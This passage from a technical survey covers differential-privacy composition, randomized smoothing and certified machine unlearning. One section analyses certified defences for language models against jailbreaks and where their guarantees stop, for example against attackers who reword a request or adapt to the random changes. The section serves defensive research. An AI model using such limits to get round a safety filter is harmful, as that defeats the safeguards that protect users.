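whether Bob is really ill or not. In one case A is the data and B the decoy, and in the other the roles are reversed. The output therefore tells the attacker nothing about Bob, and ε is exactly zero.

Now suppose the data are one bit each for Bob, Carol and Dan, with 1 for ill, and the prior treats each bit as a fair coin flip. The algorithm runs twice on the same data:

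| Run | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The left-hand dataset appears twice, so it is the real one. The two decoys had a one-in-four chance of matching, which would have made another run necessary, so an attacker needs 2.3 runs on average. With a dataset of realistic size, two runs are almost always enough. If the epsilons had added up, the total epsilon for two runs would have been zero.

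Bai and colleagues show that protecting everyone's status, instead of only Bob's, does not fix the problem. Suppose the algorithm tosses a coin. On heads it publishes whether Carol's bit matches Bob's and whether Dan's does, and on tails it publishes whether the number of ill people is odd or even. If the data are 1, 0, 1, the first answer leaves two equally likely possibilities, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0, so each person is still as likely to be ill as healthy. The second answer, "even", also leaves each person with a 50% chance of being ill. But someone who sees both answers can identify the data, because 0, 1, 0 contains an odd number of ill people.

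Adding more priors close to the original doesn't help either. Suppose attackers put the probability that a patient with cancer is a woman between 0.35 and 0.65, and the probability that a patient without cancer is a woman between 0.4 and 0.6. An algorithm publishes two statements about a patient, such as "if this patient has cancer, she is a woman" and "if this patient does not have cancer, he is a man". It uses the patient's true sex in the statement that applies and tosses a coin for the other. Its ε is about 0.54 for a single run. But if someone runs it repeatedly on the same patient, only the statement that does not apply can change, so the first change reveals whether the patient has cancer, after three runs on average.

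Bai and colleagues acknowledge that these algorithms are pathological. All of them exploit the averaging in the definition, because the first output changes which datasets the attacker should average over.

### What composition requires

Bai and colleagues then asked what Pufferfish algorithms must satisfy for their epsilons to add. Take any pair of secrets and any dataset D in which the first is true. There must be datasets D₁, D₂, … in which the second is true, and non-negative weights β₁, β₂, … that sum to 1, such that for every output ω

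Pr[M(D) = ω] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) = ω]^β₁ · Pr[M(D₂) = ω]^β₂ · …

If one dataset has all the weight, the condition is the differential privacy inequality, with that dataset as the neighbour of D. The decoy algorithm fails the condition. Each of its outputs contains two datasets and is possible only under those two, so no fixed set of weights keeps the right-hand side above zero for every decoy.

In the proof, the number of runs is very large, so the evidence in the outputs outweighs any prior. The attacker's odds then depend only on how well the best-fitting dataset for each secret explains the outputs. Linear composition requires the logarithm of those odds to grow by at most ε per run. Bai and colleagues write this requirement as a set of linear programs, whose duals supply the weights.

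Post-processing can also break inequalities that spread the weight over several datasets. Once redundant inequalities are removed, the rest survive post-processing only if each puts all its weight on a single dataset. Pufferfish algorithms that keep both properties must therefore satisfy inequalities in the style of differential privacy. The axioms theorem of Blanc and colleagues supports a similar conclusion for independent records, whereas this result covers correlated ones. This result assumes finitely many datasets and outputs and has no δ, though Bai and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds with a δ.

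They also give a recipe for converting differentially private algorithms. Choose the b entries in the dataset most closely tied to the secret, and find a number a such that switching the secret changes the probability of all the other entries by a factor of at most e^a. An algorithm that is differentially private for single entries then satisfies Pufferfish with

ε_Pufferfish = b · ε_DP + a.

The first term is group privacy for the b entries, and the second covers any influence beyond them. Suppose a is 3 when the group is Bob alone, 0.3 when it is his household of ten, and 0.1 when it is sixty relatives and friends. With ε_DP = 0.05, the formula gives 3.05, 0.8 and 3.1. All three bounds are valid, so the hospital can claim the smallest, 0.8. For ten releases, the household bound is 5.3 rather than 8, because a counts only once.

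If the hospital's prior is wrong and the true a is larger than it thought, the guarantee weakens by at most the difference. If each probability in the prior could be off by 20% in either direction, adding ln 1.5, about 0.41, to a covers the error. But the recipe requires influence to fade with distance. In a town where one case can infect everybody, a stays large until b covers the whole town.

### The effect of one person's data

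Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, argue that differential privacy doesn't assume that records are independent or that the attacker already knows every record but one, because it limits a record's effect on the output rather than the correlation between them. Some researchers have concluded from examples like Bob's family that it implicitly makes one of these assumptions.

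In an example from Tschantz and colleagues, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. If an analyst conditions on Ada's record being positive, Byron's is more likely to be positive too, so both records shift the expected output. Intervening on Ada's record means changing the entry on her form and leaving everyone else's as it was, so the probability of any output changes by a factor of at most e^ε. This bound holds for every population, whether or not the records are independent, and they prove that requiring it for every population is equivalent to differential privacy with δ = 0. Intervening on Ada's genes could change both records, since Byron inherits from her, and the limit would then be e^2ε.

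The parameter ε limits a ratio that medical researchers call relative risk, with one person's record as the treatment and the algorithm's output as the outcome. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that this is why differential privacy has proved useful outside privacy, in problems where the aim is to limit the size of an effect.

On this reading, the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a guarantee that differential privacy does not offer. The attacker becomes almost certain that Bob is ill, but Bob's own record changes the odds by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. His relatives' records account for the rest, and the attacker would have learned nearly as much if Bob had stayed out of the data. Mary's insurer learned about her in the same way in the smoking study. Frank McSherry distinguishes "secrets from you", which differential privacy protects, from "secrets about you", which it may not.

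The two camps accept each other's theorems but disagree about which promise people need. Kifer and Machanavajjhala grant that differential privacy is often appropriate when a person's only choice is whether to have their record deleted. But a family might want to withdraw together, and deleting Bob's record leaves in place the records of relatives he has already infected. The causal promise is useful to someone deciding whether to fill in a form, but less useful to a hospital that already holds the whole family's records and is deciding what to publish.

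### Protecting only a preference

A privacy definition can be customized without priors. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapts differential privacy to a common method of training language models on human judgments. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. The text is often public or machine-written, but the choice may reveal the person's politics or beliefs. Under the paper's definition, preference privacy, two examples are neighbours if they have the same prompt and the same two responses but opposite preferences. The definition is otherwise ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0, and it composes adaptively and survives post-processing.

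The narrower definition needs much less noise. Reversing a preference changes the gradient along only one direction, which depends on the text alone, so the algorithm has to randomize just one number, ψ. This number lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the model leans towards the response the person rejected. With the opposite preference, it would be ψ − 1. At ε = ln 3, the algorithm replaces ψ with ψ + 0.5 three times out of four and with ψ − 1.5 otherwise. The opposite preference leads to the same two values with their probabilities exchanged, so the ratio of probabilities is 3, as in the tax survey. The average is still ψ, so the errors tend to cancel over a batch.

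Jiang and colleagues tested this on a model with three billion parameters and a dataset of conversations. They measured how often training had favoured the response that people preferred, where guessing would score 50%:

| Method | ε | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | none | 64.8% |
| New method | 1 | 63.6% |
| Randomized response on the preferences | 1 | 60.3% |
| Ordinary private training, which also protects the text | 16 | 55% |

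Scores varied by about one percentage point between repeated runs, so the new method nearly matched training without privacy. The method also required changing an earlier stage of training, which normally uses only the preferred responses and would have revealed the preferences before the private stage began. The changed stage trains equally on both responses.

The definition does not protect sensitive prompts, as Jiang and colleagues state. It also protects only single choices, so an annotator who judged twenty political prompts gets only the group guarantee, which at ε = 1 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of nearly 500 million. A developer who wants to protect annotators rather than single choices should treat two datasets as neighbours when they differ in all of one annotator's choices, and accept more noise.

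Either version compares two specific inputs and takes its probabilities only from the algorithm's random choices, which is what composition depends on. It is therefore safer to fit a definition to an application by choosing which inputs count as neighbours, and to use beliefs about the data only afterwards, to work out what a given ε implies, as in the formula with a and b. A mistaken belief then means a larger ε than expected, whereas under a definition built on averages, a second run may expose everything. Before adopting a new definition, a designer can check whether some algorithm satisfies it with ε = 0 but reveals its input when run twice.

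## Randomized smoothing: stability under small changes to the input

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that people can't distinguish from the original. Researchers call such copies adversarial examples. An attacker can search for tiny pixel changes that cause the error. A small sticker on a stop sign could also make a self-driving car's classifier label the sign as a yield sign. Most early defences stopped only the attacks their designers knew about, and better attacks soon broke them. Researchers therefore looked for proofs that no small change could alter the label.

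Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, found that differential privacy supplies most of a proof that a classifier is stable under small changes to its input. They treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a classifier is differentially private with respect to the pixels, changing a few of them can change its output distribution only slightly. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise when the classifier is used, and it does not protect the privacy of the people in the training data.

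Two images are now neighbours if they are at most a distance L apart. Most results use the 2-norm as the distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From private scores to a stable label

A classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and picks the highest. PixelDP's noise makes the scores random, so it picks the label with the highest expected score. Let A_k(x) be the random score of label k on image x, and suppose the scores are (ε, δ)-differentially private. The definition limits probabilities, while the classifier uses averages. But the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral of the probability that it exceeds t, and "the score exceeds t" is one of the sets S that the definition covers. For any neighbouring image x′, therefore,

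E[A_k(x)] = ∫₀¹ Pr[A_k(x) > t] dt ≤ ∫₀¹ (e^ε · Pr[A_k(x′) > t] + δ) dt = e^ε · E[A_k(x′)] + δ.

Let k be the winning label on x and i any other label. Applying the inequality to k gives a floor for its score on x′, and applying it to i with the images exchanged gives a ceiling:

E[A_k(x′)] ≥ (E[A_k(x)] − δ) / e^ε and E[A_i(x′)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ.

Label k wins on every neighbouring image if the floor is above the ceiling for every i, which rearranges to

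E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Suppose ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. If the top two scores are 0.80 and 0.20, the right-hand side is 2.72 × 0.20 + 0.026, or about 0.57. The top score exceeds this, so the condition holds. The winner's score can't fall below 0.48, and the runner-up's can't rise above 0.34. If the scores are 0.65 and 0.30, the right-hand side is about 0.84 and the condition fails. The proof then can't rule out that the winner's score falls as low as 0.39 and the runner-up's rises as high as 0.50, but this doesn't show that an adversarial example exists.

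A δ of 0.01 would be too risky for a medical database, but here it can shift an average score by at most 0.01. The classifier also runs many times on the same image to estimate the averages. By composition, these runs would use up any privacy budget, but that doesn't matter here because the image doesn't need to be kept private and the proof depends only on the distribution of a single run.

### Noise in one layer covers the later ones

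A neural network computes its scores in layers, each working on the output of the one before. PixelDP adds noise after an early layer, in proportion to L and to the sensitivity of the layers up to that point. All the later layers are post-processing, so the guarantee for the noisy layer also holds for the scores. The only requirement is that no connection carries information about the exact image around the noise to a later layer.

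Designers can therefore add the noise where sensitivity is easy to calculate. For noise added to the image itself, the sensitivity is 1. For noise added after a first layer that only multiplies and adds, it depends only on that layer's weights. The bounds on sensitivity get looser as the noise is added deeper in the network. Training tends to enlarge the weights of the layers before the noise, which makes the signal stronger relative to the noise and voids the guarantee. To prevent this, Lecuyer and colleagues hold the sensitivity of those layers fixed during training.

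For ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the researchers trained a small network to reproduce its input image, put the noise inside it, and placed it in front of Google's existing Inception network. They then adjusted Inception briefly instead of fully retraining it. The combined system correctly labelled 60% of test images with a guarantee against any change with a 2-norm of up to 0.1. Its ordinary accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower than Inception's. Earlier guarantees had depended on the internal details of each network and had been tested only on small networks.

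### A tighter radius

The condition above is looser than it needs to be, because a single ε and δ describe Gaussian noise only roughly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced it with an exact analysis. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run an ordinary classifier on the noisy image, and define a smoothed classifier that returns the most probable label. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every image closer than

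R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. From the same numbers, the PixelDP condition gives a radius of only about 0.2, even with the most favourable δ.

The proof considers every classifier that gives the top label with probability p_A on noisy copies of x, and finds the one that does worst when an attacker moves x by a distance d. This worst classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Its probability of giving the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). With two labels, the label changes only when this probability reaches one half, at d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, 0.9 falls to 0.5 at a distance of 0.64. Since the classifier could have this flat boundary,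 nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

The theorem holds for any classifier, including a network of any size or design. *Position* (2025) reports that this worst-case analysis has given better certificates than differential privacy or Rényi divergence. Cohen and colleagues dropped the name PixelDP because their proof no longer used differential privacy. The proof still compares two overlapping bell curves, as the audits of private training do.

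### A certificate for one model at one input

This guarantee applies to a single trained model at a single input, whereas differential privacy is a property of the training algorithm. The radius R depends on how the network labels noisy copies of a particular photograph, so another photograph may have a smaller radius or none. A single image inside the radius with a different label would refute the certificate.

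Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their program runs the network on 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then on 100,000 more to count how often that label appears. It computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, uses one minus that bound for p_B, and abstains if the bound is one half or less. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the top label, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is about 0.63 instead of 0.64. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling proves more here than in a privacy audit because the theorem covers all the altered images, so the program has to estimate only one number at one image.

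A stable label can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. The original ImageNet results, with the best noise level for each radius, were:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
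| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Later work has improved on these figures. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% at a radius of 0.5 by removing the noise with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures) and then running an ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, December 2025) reported further gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier methods at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Accuracy is still much lower at large radii.

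Published certificates, like published privacy proofs, can contain mistakes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examined a defence called AuditVotes, which discards some noisy copies before counting the votes. The theorem for AuditVotes uses each label's share of the remaining votes, but its proof is about each label's share of all copies. If 60 of 100 copies remain and 54 of those are labelled "cat", the theorem uses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which give a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5. The proof supports only 0.54 and 0.06, which give a radius of 0.41.

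### Defences with several steps

A fixed amount of noise suits some images better than others, and much of an image may be irrelevant to its label. A defence could analyse each image first and adapt the noise to it, but an attacker could then influence that analysis too. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* that several earlier adaptive defences had no valid proof. They supplied one by returning to differential privacy and its adaptive composition theorems.

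They began by deriving Cohen's radius again from f-differential privacy, which composes simply when the noise is Gaussian. If the steps use noise levels σ₁, σ₂, …, the whole defence has the radius of a single step with

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …).

Two steps with σ = 0.71 each are therefore equivalent to one step with σ = 0.5. Averaging two separate noisy copies of the image would also give σ = 0.5, so letting the second step depend on the first does not weaken the guarantee.

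The defence by Lyu and colleagues first uses a noisy image to produce a mask that fades out irrelevant pixels, then adds noise to the masked image and classifies it. Masking helps against an attacker who may change every pixel by a small amount, because changes to masked pixels no longer affect the second step. If the mask removes three quarters of the pixels, the second step needs only half as much noise. Masking does not help against an attacker limited by the 2-norm, who could put the whole change into the remaining pixels. The method raised ordinary accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on a benchmark that Lyu and colleagues designed to reward masking. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

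*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to many steps. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and refines it into a picture. At each step, the method moves the picture slightly towards the real image and adds fresh noise, which makes the step a differentially private algorithm with the real image as its database. A "privacy filter" adds up the privacy losses and cuts off access to the real image before the total exceeds a limit fixed in advance, so everything afterwards is post-processing.

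They tested this on 250 ImageNet photographs, with a classifier that is right 88.6% of the time without noise. The table gives the share that each method labelled correctly without abstaining, at a radius of zero:

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, one denoising step | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| Many denoising steps without guidance, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
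| Guided denoising, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

Guidance beats the single denoising step at the two higher noise levels, but it beats unguided denoising by only two or three photographs. So far, composition has improved the theory of these defences more than their accuracy.

Sun and colleagues got their larger gains by using two smoothed classifiers, without a composition theorem from differential privacy. The first classifier chooses a noise level for the image, and the second uses that level to choose the label. If the noise level is stable within one radius and the label within another, the result is stable within the smaller of the two. The chances of error in the two certificates add up, and running both classifiers takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

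### Small distances, many dimensions and many samples

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. These are small changes to a photograph with 50,000 pixels. Shifting the whole photograph sideways by one pixel usually produces a much larger distance, although a person would hardly notice. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls such distances convenient but imperfect proxies for human perception. One person's record is a natural unit of change for privacy, but nobody has found an equally natural unit for images.

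The guarantee covers only much smaller changes per pixel if the attacker may change every pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so changing each by r gives a total change with a 2-norm of about 388r. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers changes of about 0.0016 per number, less than half of one brightness level. Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that this square-root dependence on dimension is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions. However, Cohen and colleagues observe that higher-resolution images remain recognizable under more noise, so designers can raise σ along with the resolution.

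The number of noisy copies sampled also limits the certified radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, p_A could still be as low as 0.001^(1/n) at the 99.9% confidence level. With σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is about 0.75 for 100 copies and 1.9 for 100,000, so a thousand times more computation increases it only two and a half times. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a language model to classify network traffic, with 200 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, so its certified radii cannot exceed about 0.45.

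In 2019 each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on one graphics processor. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds and needed 100 noisy copies of the image, but with so few copies the program abstained on 12% of images. An attacker could also force it to abstain by moving an image close to the edge of its radius, where the top label barely has a majority.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once and approximate how noise would affect its scores, which makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. They say the guarantee is still formal, but the calculation treats most of the network as a linear function near the image, and its confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximation. If the network is strongly nonlinear there, the certified radius could be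 too large.

### Language models

Gaussian noise suits pixels because they are numbers. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adding a little noise to a token does not produce another token. A chatbot's output is also text, and two answers with the same meaning may share few words, so a majority vote requires first sorting the answers into classes.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply smoothing to models that take an image and a text prompt. They add noise only to the image and have a second language model judge each answer "harmful" or "harmless". If most answers are judged harmless, Cohen's formula gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter that majority verdict. The certificate does not cover changes to the prompt. They also estimate that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number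 of samples would reduce the radius only slightly.

The judge makes mistakes. If it errs with probability e in both directions, a true share p of harmless answers appears as q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Solving for p gives

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

With q = 0.85 and e = 0.05, p is 0.89. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is a safe underestimate of p whenever q is above one half and e is below one half. This assumes that the judge is as likely to mislabel a harmless answer as a harmful one. Suppose instead that it never labels a harmless answer harmful but labels 40% of harmful answers harmless. If only a third of the answers are harmless, it will label 60% of them harmless, and the vote will certify the wrong outcome.

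In 2023, Alexander Robey and colleagues published SmoothLLM, the first defence with a certificate against attacks through the prompt. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a vote on whether the responses are harmful. The certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models and found that the success rate declined gradually as more characters changed and did not reach zero. The paper instead assumes that an attack has at most some small probability of succeeding after k changes, and estimates that probability from experiments. This assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee holds only for attacks like those in the experiments, and only if the attacker does not adapt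 to the defence's random changes.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair each altered prompt before the model sees it, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. Their theorem concerns the vote. If the model refuses each altered copy of a harmful prompt with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

then a vote over N copies leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − β. For β = 0.05, the model must refuse 89% of the time with 10 copies, or 62% with 100. The vote turns a reliable majority into near certainty, but nothing in the theorem shows that a new attack will leave the model with such a majority. PixelDP proves the corresponding step, because its inequality limits what any small change can do to the scores.

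*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a certificate closer to PixelDP's. The defence hides all but k randomly chosen tokens of the user's text and has the model decide whether the request is safe or harmful. It repeats this many times and takes a vote. The certificate assumes that the attacker can edit only the user's text, not the developer's instructions or template.

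Suppose the text has N tokens and the attacker replaces R of them. A random selection of k tokens misses all the replacements with probability

P = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The verdict on those selections can't change. At worst, every other selection switches to the losing side, so the verdict is certain to survive only if its lead exceeds 2(1 − P). With 50 tokens of which the model sees 10, P is 0.80 for one replacement and 0.50 for three. Even a unanimous vote then certifies at most three replaced tokens.

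Cheng and colleagues give a weaker condition, that the lead must exceed 1 − 2P, which appears to be an error. With three replacements, it would certify any majority, including a vote of 60% to 40%, although the attacker might control nearly half of the selections and could reverse that result. The paper's experiments do not depend on the formula. On a Llama 3 model, the defence cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. But a certificate for three replaced tokens would not cover an attacker who rewords the whole request.

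## Certified unlearning: a deleted record compared with retraining

People whose records were used to train a model may later want them deleted, and European data protection law gives them a right to ask. Erasing the stored file is easy, but the model may have memorized parts of it. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data solves this, but for large models it is too expensive to do for every request. Machine unlearning is the search for procedures that have the same effect with less computation.

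One approach splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' answers. Deleting a record then requires retraining only the model that used it, though the combination may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data. Other methods adjust the parameters of the existing model, and these need a definition of successful unlearning.

### The definition

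Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the records to delete) and D∖F the retain set. The training algorithm A produces a model, and the unlearning algorithm U receives that model together with D and F. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, call U an (ε, δ)-unlearning algorithm if there is a reference algorithm R such that, for every D and F and every set S of possible models,

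Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. R never sees the forget set, so its output can reveal nothing about the deleted records beyond what the retain set implies.

Differential privacy compares one algorithm on two datasets, whereas unlearning compares two procedures that end with the same retain set. A differentially private algorithm must protect everybody before anyone has asked for deletion, but U is told which records to remove. Perfect unlearning is therefore possible, since retraining satisfies the definition with ε and δ both zero and still gives a useful model. A differentially private algorithm with both at zero has to ignore its data. The unlearning definition does not cover the model in use before the deletion, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct deleted records by comparing the models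 from before and after.

Many people may ask for deletion, so the guarantee has to cover all the records in the forget set as a group. A model trained with differential privacy hardly depends on any one record, so its developer can delete a few records without changing the model. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) describes this as a generic route to unlearning, but it works only for small forget sets. By group privacy, training with an ε of 0.1 gives an unlearning ε of 1 for ten records. The developer would have to train with an ε of about 0.0002 to get an unlearning ε of 1 for 4,500 records.

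The definition leaves the choice of R open. Some earlier work required R to be the original training algorithm. Koloskova and colleagues instead let R retrain the model and then run U on it with an empty forget set. Noise then degrades R's output as much as it degrades the unlearned model, which makes it easier to prove that the two are close. This choice of R hides the deleted records equally well, but R no longer produces the model the company would have had without them. An algorithm that replaces every model with random numbers satisfies the definition perfectly, because R can do the same.

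This freedom is limited because a single R has to serve every forget set. Suppose Alice's record is added to a retain set and then deleted, and in a second case the same happens with Bob's. R receives the same data in both cases, so both unlearned models must be close to the same reference distribution, and therefore to each other.

### Convex models

The first certified methods covered simple models. In 2020 Chuan Guo and colleagues applied the (ε, δ) inequality from differential privacy to linear classifiers, whose training error forms a bowl with one lowest point. Deleting a few records changes the bowl slightly. Their method estimates the new lowest point from the bowl's slope and curvature, moves the parameters there in one step, and uses random noise to hide the remaining error.

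*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a general recipe. If the updated parameters are within a distance Δ of the retrained ones, it is enough to add Gaussian noise to every parameter with standard deviation

σ ≥ Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Here Δ is the sensitivity. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7 times Δ. The method is of little use for neural networks because there is usually no good bound on Δ. Their training error has many local minima, and deleting one record can lead training to a different one.

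Rounding can break a certificate even for a convex model. In ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, a program can delete a record exactly by subtracting its contribution from two stored tables and solving for the coefficients again. But computers round their results, and the errors build up over many deletions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* that a program can solve its stored equations with zero error and still not match the retrained model, because the equations contain the accumulated rounding errors. Their system keeps a proven bound on those errors and withholds a model if it can't show that the model is close enough to the retrained one.

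### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the training error. Their method limits the distance between models by force, then covers it with noise. It fine-tunes the trained model, meaning that it continues the training, on the retain set alone:

1. If the vector of parameters is longer than C₀, shrink it to that length.
2. Compute a gradient on a batch of retained examples, shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer, and move the parameters against it by γ times its length, where γ is the learning rate.
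3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T rounds, then fine-tune normally, without clipping or noise.

To see why this works, imagine a parallel run that starts from a retrained model and uses the same batches. After step 1 the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. Each round can push them apart by up to 2γC₁ more, if their gradients point in opposite directions. The noise therefore has to hide a gap of up to 2(C₀ + γC₁T), and the noise from T rounds has a combined variance of Tσ². Koloskova and colleagues prove that it is enough to set

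σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T).

The normal fine-tuning at the end is post-processing, because it never uses the forget set.

The noise per round is smallest at T = C₀/(γC₁). With C₀ = C₁ = 1, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is 100 rounds with σ of about 2. Output perturbation, a simpler method that adds all the noise at once, would require a σ of 9.7. But over the 100 rounds the noise accumulates to about 20 per parameter, in a model whose parameter vector started with a length of at most 1. To reduce the damage, Koloskova and colleagues offer a version that also shrinks all the parameters in every round, by half in one of their tests, which shrinks the old noise too. In practice they also use a tighter calculation of σ. Another variant, model clipping, clips the whole parameter vector in each round instead of the gradient, and every round multiplies δ by a fixed factor below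 1.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network of about 20,000 parameters. They deleted a random 10% of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and counted the passes through the data that each method needed to reach a given accuracy:

| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
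| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The savings shrink as the target accuracy rises. A harder test with 100 categories started from a network trained on public images and applied unlearning only to its last few layers. Unlearning reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, while retraining took 34. Differentially private training, with its noise set by group privacy, never got above 20% in 50 passes, even with an ε of 50.

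### The collapse in accuracy

Noisy fine-tuning works less well on larger networks. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied it to a small transformer that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 88% accuracy. Accuracy fell below 20% as soon as unlearning began, and 300 steps of normal fine-tuning did not restore it. Every parameter receives noise of the same size, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while clipping limits the gradient's length to C₁. With millions of parameters, the noise is much larger than the gradient.

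Dolgova and Stich also argue that this kind of guarantee is too strong, because it covers any two starting models, including one with random parameters. After the same rounds, a model that started from the trained parameters must be almost indistinguishable from one that started from random ones. If unlearning misses some accuracy target 1% of the time, then at ε = 1 the random start misses it at most about 2.7% of the time. Noisy fine-tuning would then be an equally fast way to train from scratch, so it can't be both accurate and much faster than the best retraining. By the same reasoning, the savings in the table can't have depended much on what the original models had learned.

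The proposed remedy divides the parameters into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, so that training can adapt before the next block is disturbed. It also replaces the clipping radius C₀ with a much smaller value, half the estimated distance between the trained model and a retrained one. In an experiment that deleted a whole category of photographs, the unlearned model had a test accuracy of 83.4%, against 86.1% after retraining. Unlearning took less than a minute, compared with 46 minutes for retraining.

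The guarantee now depends on the estimated distance, which comes from ten pairs of training runs. Ten pairs are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, that one pair in four would exceed the largest distance observed, whereas δ is supposed to allow only one in 100,000. Dolgova and Stich present the certificate as conditional on the estimate, and show how to recalculate ε for a finished run if the estimate turns out to be too low.

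### Deletion requests that depend on the model

The definition fixes the forget set in advance. Koloskova and colleagues note that it covers a sequence of deletions only if the requests are non-adaptive, meaning they do not depend on earlier models. But people may ask for deletion because of something a model has revealed.

Suppose a hospital's first model reveals whether Bob is ill. Carol, whose record is also in the data, studies the model and asks for her record to be deleted only if Bob is ill. Bob then asks for his own record to be deleted. The hospital retrains from scratch after each request, so ε is zero for any list of requests fixed in advance. But someone who knows Carol's rule, and can tell from the final model whether her record was used, learns whether Bob is ill.

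Training the first model with differential privacy would limit this leak. Carol's decision would then be post-processing of an output that barely depends on Bob's record. Differential privacy has adaptive composition from the start, while an unlearning method must prove it separately.

### Forged training logs

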